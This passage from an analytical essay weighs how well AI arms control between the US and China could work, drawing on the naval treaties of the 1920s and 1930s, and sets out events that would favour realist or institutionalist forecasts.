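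The speed of AI progress is a more serious difficulty. The earlier calculation about hidden cheating assumed that the victim could still respond after discovering a breach. Daley warns that if monitors find a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide information but no warning. Governments could partly address this by limiting large data centres, which take much longer to build than a model takes to train. They could also review the limits every few months. The naval powers usually waited several years between conferences, which suited battleships but would leave an AI threshold badly out of date.

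Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, also point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies lead that of AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules. Private shipyards built many of the warships of the 1920s, but only governments bought them, so Congress could prevent a cruiser from being built by refusing to pay for it. AI companies have millions of customers besides governments, so a government would have to restrain them by law instead of declining to buy their products.

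This makes an agreement harder to carry out, but not impossible. Governments already regulate private chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Private companies also employ many people who might report a violation, and they need chips, electricity and cloud services from other companies that keep records. But competing firms find it difficult to cooperate even without an international rivalry. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two American companies cannot easily arrange to test models that are already public, Chinese and American companies are unlikely to open their secret ones to each other unless their governments insist.

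### Events that would favour one forecast

Another broad statement from Trump and Xi about human control of AI would fit both the realist and institutionalist forecasts. So would an agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists, or a withdrawal from an agreement after one country's aims changed. Other events would help tell the forecasts apart.

| Event | Outcome that favours realism | Outcome that favours institutionalism |
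|---|---|---|
| A serious AI accident | The government responsible says nothing, or uses the channel only to deny blame | It reports the accident before the other side finds out |
| A crisis over Taiwan or chip exports | The AI talks stop | Officials keep talking and use the channel |
| Better monitoring, with little change in power or relations | The governments still refuse strict limits | They accept limits that they had refused as impossible to verify |
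| Discovery of a minor violation | The injured government ignores it or abandons the agreement | It responds in proportion, and both sides return to compliance |
| A limit on large training runs | Each side gives up only runs it did not want or could not afford | A government stops a run that its companies were ready to begin |

The first opportunity may come from the incident channel. A government has little to lose by reporting an accident its rival has already noticed. Reporting one the rival might never have discovered would mean accepting embarrassment for the sake of future cooperation, which is hard to explain if the channel has no value. One such report would be weak evidence, since an official might have panicked, but a realist would find several difficult to dismiss.

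The effect of better monitoring would be even more informative, because the two schools disagree about whether information can change behaviour when power and interests stay the same. The naval record should caution institutionalists, because the cruiser agreement of 1930 followed a change of leaders and a new American building programme rather than better monitoring. If states agree to limit AI only after a new president takes office or the supply of chips changes greatly, realists will have a good case that monitoring made little difference.

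A cancelled training run would also need careful checking, because companies abandon projects when they run short of money or find a better method, and a government could present such a decision as a concession. The most convincing case would be a run that a company already had the chips, electricity and money to carry out, and that it began soon after the agreement ended.
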